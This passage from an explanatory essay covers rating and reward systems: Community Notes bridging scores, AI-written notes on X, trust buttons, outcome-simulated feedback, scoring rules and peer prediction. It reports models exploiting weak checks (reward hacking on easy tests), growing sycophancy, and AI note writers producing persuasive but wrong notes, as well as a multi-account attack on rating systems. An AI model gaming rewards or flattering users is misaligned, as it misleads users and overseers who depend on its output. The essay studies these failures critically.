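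| Insulting note | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 78% |
| Traffic counts | 28 of 40 | 7 of 10 | 70% |

The insulting note wins a simple vote. To score it by the formula, let μ + iᵤ be 0.2 for everyone:

0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.95 (cyclists)

0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.10 (drivers)

The solution is fₙ = 0.425 and iₙ = 0.325, so the viewpoint term accounts for most of the cyclists' enthusiasm. For the note with the traffic counts, fₙ is 0 and iₙ is 0.5.

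The real system estimates all these numbers together, and it penalises large values of iₙ five times as heavily as large viewpoint factors. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that this penalty works like adding about nine ratings that contribute nothing. With 50 ratings, both scores are multiplied by 50/59, which lowers them to about 0.28 and 0.42, and only the second note appears on X.

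Bridging corrects for approval from like-minded people, but not for mistakes that both sides make. If cyclists and drivers both believe an invented study, the note citing it will get a high score.

Twitter's own evidence for the method came from surveys that measured persuasion. In one survey, people who saw notes chosen by the formula were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by a large majority of raters, the figure was 22%. Wojcik and colleagues had used that survey to choose between algorithms, so chance probably inflated the 41% a little. In the next survey, which included notes slightly below the bar for publication, the effect was 26%. The researchers counted any fall in agreement with the tweet as better understanding, so they would have counted a false but convincing note as an improvement.

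Other studies checked accuracy. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. That is impressive, though note writers can cite a large official literature on vaccines.

*Fact-check?* (2026) covers a wider range of posts and uses the verdicts of X's chatbot Grok to sort them into true and false. Contributors had written critical notes on 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false and 10.0% of those it judged true. X displayed 27.5% of the notes on posts judged false and 15.5% of the notes on posts judged true. So the ratings filtered out some bad corrections, but the contributors' choice of which posts to criticize separated false posts from true ones more strongly. Grok makes mistakes too, and over a third of the displayed notes on "true"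 posts only added context or corrected a detail.

Raters don't seem to mark notes down for rhetoric. *Truth with a Twist* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.039) between the number of persuasion techniques in a note and how helpful people rated it. Notes that oversimplified causes or consequences got slightly higher ratings.

The formula's caution also delays notes. The traffic-count note would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40, while a note that everybody found helpful would need nine. Laprevotte reports that X publishes 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will ever see the post have already seen it. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, put the median delay at more than 15 hours. In its case study of two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% of the popular false claims it sampled got a visible note.

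Laprevotte estimates that a third of the notes held back only by their score would pass if they kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. Many never will, because people have stopped rating them. He proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has already published. On past data, this rule would have published notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier, which helps but doesn't solve the problem.

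Requiring fewer ratings would also make cheating easier. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one person runs several accounts. Some accounts rate old notes as a left-wing user would, and others as a right-wing user would. They then all rate the same new note as helpful, which the formula counts as agreement across the political divide. In X's data, up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could have passed the threshold with fewer than ten such ratings. The study tested only the core formula, and X, which employs several of the researchers, has since added defences.

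Raters who cheat can also suppress a good note. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20% of raters did so by coordinating. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) suggests watching for a sudden fall in one group's published notes, but warns that the formula often assigns notes to the wrong group.

### Training a model to write notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these ratings to train AI note writers. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft and combine the predictions into an expected iₙ, which would be the reward. People would still decide which notes to publish.

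They also warned that a model trained this way might produce "persuasive, emotionally resonant, and seemingly neutral notes" that are wrong but backed by what looks like solid evidence, or might settle on one bland style that offends nobody. Both outcomes follow from the covariance formula for RLHF. Bridging removes what appeals to only one side, but fluent prose and links to respectable sources appeal to everyone, so they stay in iₙ and training increases them.

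X began accepting notes from AI writers in September 2025. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one for three months, using general-purpose models that they had not trained on ratings. It wrote 1,614 notes. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18. Raters were more likely to credit the AI notes with good sources (58% against 51%) and less likely to call them argumentative. But they marked the two kinds as incorrect about equally often (24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human ones), so the advantage seems to have come from sourcing and tone. Raters also complained more often that the AI's notes weren't needed, often because it had treated a joke as a serious claim.

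X then trained a version of Grok on what people had previously found helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this version and an ordinary one each draft up to three notes. A scoring model picks the best, other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, and another deletes notes whose first few ratings look poor. This is best-of-N with several more rounds of selection. In June 2026 the system wrote 52% of the notes X published.

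Miller and colleagues report that the trained writer was usually faster than other writers, and that its notes won approval more often while taking less of the raters' time. None of these measures shows whether a note is true. The people judging the notes also belong to the same community whose ratings trained the writer. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o had the same weakness. And because the training and the filters operate together, the results can't show how much the training contributed.

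Human ratings stop some errors. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that wrongly dated a video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. The video was from the previous month. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft. Screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz posted the claim.

X has also tried letting people correct the AI's drafts. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of these notes. The AI was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected a fact or added context, and challenges to a draft's main claim improved its score the most. These notes were still published less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. A written correction contains much more information than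 a vote, but it takes more effort to give.

### Asking whether people trust it

Readers can like a post without believing it. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, Globig, Holtz and Sharot (2023) added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to a simulated social media site in six experiments with 951 participants. Participants saw up to a hundred news stories, half of them false. They shared more true stories relative to false ones when feedback came as trusts and distrusts.

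The new buttons make readers think briefly about accuracy, and authors learn that accuracy is rewarded. Ceylan and Wood (2026), who also propose a Trust button, emphasize the effect on authors. They argue that people rewarded with likes form a habit of sharing whatever gets attention, and that a different reward could change this habit.

Users of a simulated site have no following to lose or election to win. On a real site, a party's supporters could press "trust" on everything their side posts, which would turn the button into another like. Combining the button with bridging would help prevent that, but neither would detect the invented study of forty cities.

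Surveys of considered preference ask people what they would like to see more of, which makes the reward depend less on impulse. They seem to help more with outrage on feeds than with flattery from chatbots, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments still preferred the flattery afterwards. Few people answer surveys, so a platform would have to train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and optimising for those predictions would also reward content that the model wrongly rates highly.

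### Waiting for the consequences

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether a laptop can run her design software, and it can't. If the chatbot says yes, she rates the answer 9 out of 10 on the spot, and if it admits the problem, she rates it 6. A week later, she would give the false answer 2 and the honest one 8. Training on the later ratings instead of the immediate ones therefore rewards the honest answer rather than the false one.

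Developers don't like to wait to see how advice turns out, and most users never come back to revise a rating. *RLHS* (2025) avoids both problems by having a model simulate the outcome and showing it to the rater before she scores the advice, so she doesn't have to rely on the chatbot's own prediction. Across three simulated advice tasks and experiments with people, training on these ratings left users better off than training on immediate feedback, and they remained satisfied.

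This approach depends on the simulator. It works for laptops because the consequence arrives soon and is easy to recognise. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold over many stages. Outcomes can also mislead. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, the simulated users who skipped their medication reported enjoying it, so a rating given afterwards would have rewarded the bad advice. A man who stops speaking to his brother because a chatbot took his side also won't see how things would have gone if he had apologised.

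r/ChangeMyView could try a version of this by asking posters to confirm a delta after three months. That would catch people who had pretended to change their minds, as well as those who soon changed them back. It wouldn't catch someone who had gone on believing the invented study.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

When a question eventually has an answer, people can earn rewards for being right about it. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, penalises a forecast by

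(q − o)²

where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better.

If a forecaster privately believes the probability is p, her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the last term. The first term is zero only when q = p, so she does best by saying exactly what she believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

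Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that journey times will fall after the lanes open. Her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.30 if she claims to be certain, and 0.25 if she reports 50%. If the penalty were the distance between q and o, without the square, she would do better to exaggerate, because her expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

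A delta rewards changing someone else's belief in whichever direction the thread's rules allow. Wei and colleagues call this kind of objective underspecified because it leaves open how the persuader changes the belief. One could reward both persuasion and accuracy by scoring a commenter on how much the poster's Brier score improves. Suppose a commenter moves a poster from 30% to 80% confidence that journey times will fall. If they do fall, the poster's Brier penalty drops from 0.49 to 0.04 and the commenter earns 0.45. If they don't, the penalty rises from 0.09 to 0.64 and she loses 0.55. If she invented her evidence and privately agrees with the original 30%, she should expect to lose 0.25. She maximizes her expected reward by moving the poster to her own honest estimate.

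Forecasters can get round this too, by sticking to easy questions, where p(1 − p) is small, or by influencing the outcome. If only the top forecaster wins a prize, someone who cautiously says 70% will probably lose to someone who guessed 100% and got lucky, so people again have a reason to exaggerate. A larger problem is that most arguments on r/ChangeMyView never resolve. For example, people can bet on next year's journey times but not on whether cyclists deserve the space.

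### Paying for honesty without an answer key

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser set out in 2005, scores each person's ratings by comparing them with other people's. Simply paying two raters when they agree can penalize a rater who notices something the other missed.

In a hypothetical example, one in five cited studies is invented, and each rater flags half of the invented studies and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. When one rater flags a study, there is only a 37% chance that a second rater will flag it too, because invented studies are easy to miss. If raters are paid for agreeing with each other, the first rater can therefore expect to earn more by reporting that the study is fine.

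Peer prediction uses a rater's report to forecast what another rater will say. If she reports a problem, the system forecasts a 37% chance that the other rater will report one too. If she reports none, it forecasts 10%. Her penalty is the forecast's Brier score, which measures its error. If the other rater is honest, a rater who has found a problem expects a penalty of 0.23 for reporting it and 0.31 for hiding it, so she does better by being honest.

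Honesty isn't the only stable arrangement. If every rater always says "fine", each gets a penalty of about 0.01, while honest raters average about 0.11, so they would all do better by not checking. Raters could also settle on something easier to see than the truth, such as whether the comment sounds confident, since that predicts other people's reports very well. The system also needs good estimates of the probabilities.

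Community Notes has had a mild version of the agreement problem. In the 2022 system, raters whose early ratings matched a note's provisional status less than 66% of the time lost their influence on the final scores. This rule removes careless raters and trolls, but it also gives people a reason to guess how others will rate a note.

The economist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the organiser to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

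ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. Suppose 30% of readers say the forty-city study is invented, but people had predicted 10%. That answer earns ln 3, or about 1.1. If 70% call it real and people had predicted 90%, that answer earns about −0.25. Respondents also receive a separate reward for predicting the shares well.

The reward goes to answers that are more common than people expected, even if only a minority gives them. This encourages honesty because people tend to take their own opinion as evidence that others share it. They therefore expect everyone else to underestimate how common it is, so their true opinion seems the answer most likely to be rewarded. The proof assumes many respondents who start from the same beliefs and update them correctly, which real crowds don't do.

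Both methods reward people for reporting what they think, so if the invented study has fooled all of them, they will sincerely report that it's real and be paid for it. A delta is even weaker, because the person who awards it neither gains nor loses by being honest, and the person who persuaded him gets all the credit.

### Rewards that a program can check

Some questions don't need raters. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) lists the usual kinds of verifiable reward: known answers, unit tests that run a program to see whether it behaves correctly, and formal checkers that verify each step of a proof. Flattery doesn't affect a proof checker's result. Verifiable rewards have produced large gains in mathematics and code.

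A model trained to pass an automatic check can still exploit what the check leaves out, as Wen and colleagues' models did when only the two easiest tests counted. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but that may not be the statement they meant. Correctness on checkable questions also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on others. OLMo 3, for example, became more sycophantic during this stage of its training.

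A program can check parts of an ordinary argument. It could look up the forty-city study, find that it doesn't exist and withhold the reward, which would have settled that example when neither votes nor deltas could. The quotation check in Khan and colleagues' debates worked similarly. X requires new AI note writers to show that at least 95% of their notes have links that load, but a link can load and have nothing to do with the claim. If a model is rewarded only for citing real studies, it will also be rewarded for citing real studies that don't support its conclusions. Judging whether a study supports a conclusion takes somebody who understands both.

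Some claims can't be settled by looking them up. Whether bicycle lanes slow traffic depends on the streets, the hours and what would have happened without the lanes. Careful research can narrow down the answer, but probably not before the thread ends. Whether the city should build them also depends on how much a driver's five minutes matter compared with a cyclist's safety, and people can disagree about that even if they agree on every measurement.

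The same limit applies in science, where no test suite can determine which research is worth pursuing. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* trained a model to make this judgment by using citations as the reward, so the model learned from what scientists had chosen to cite.
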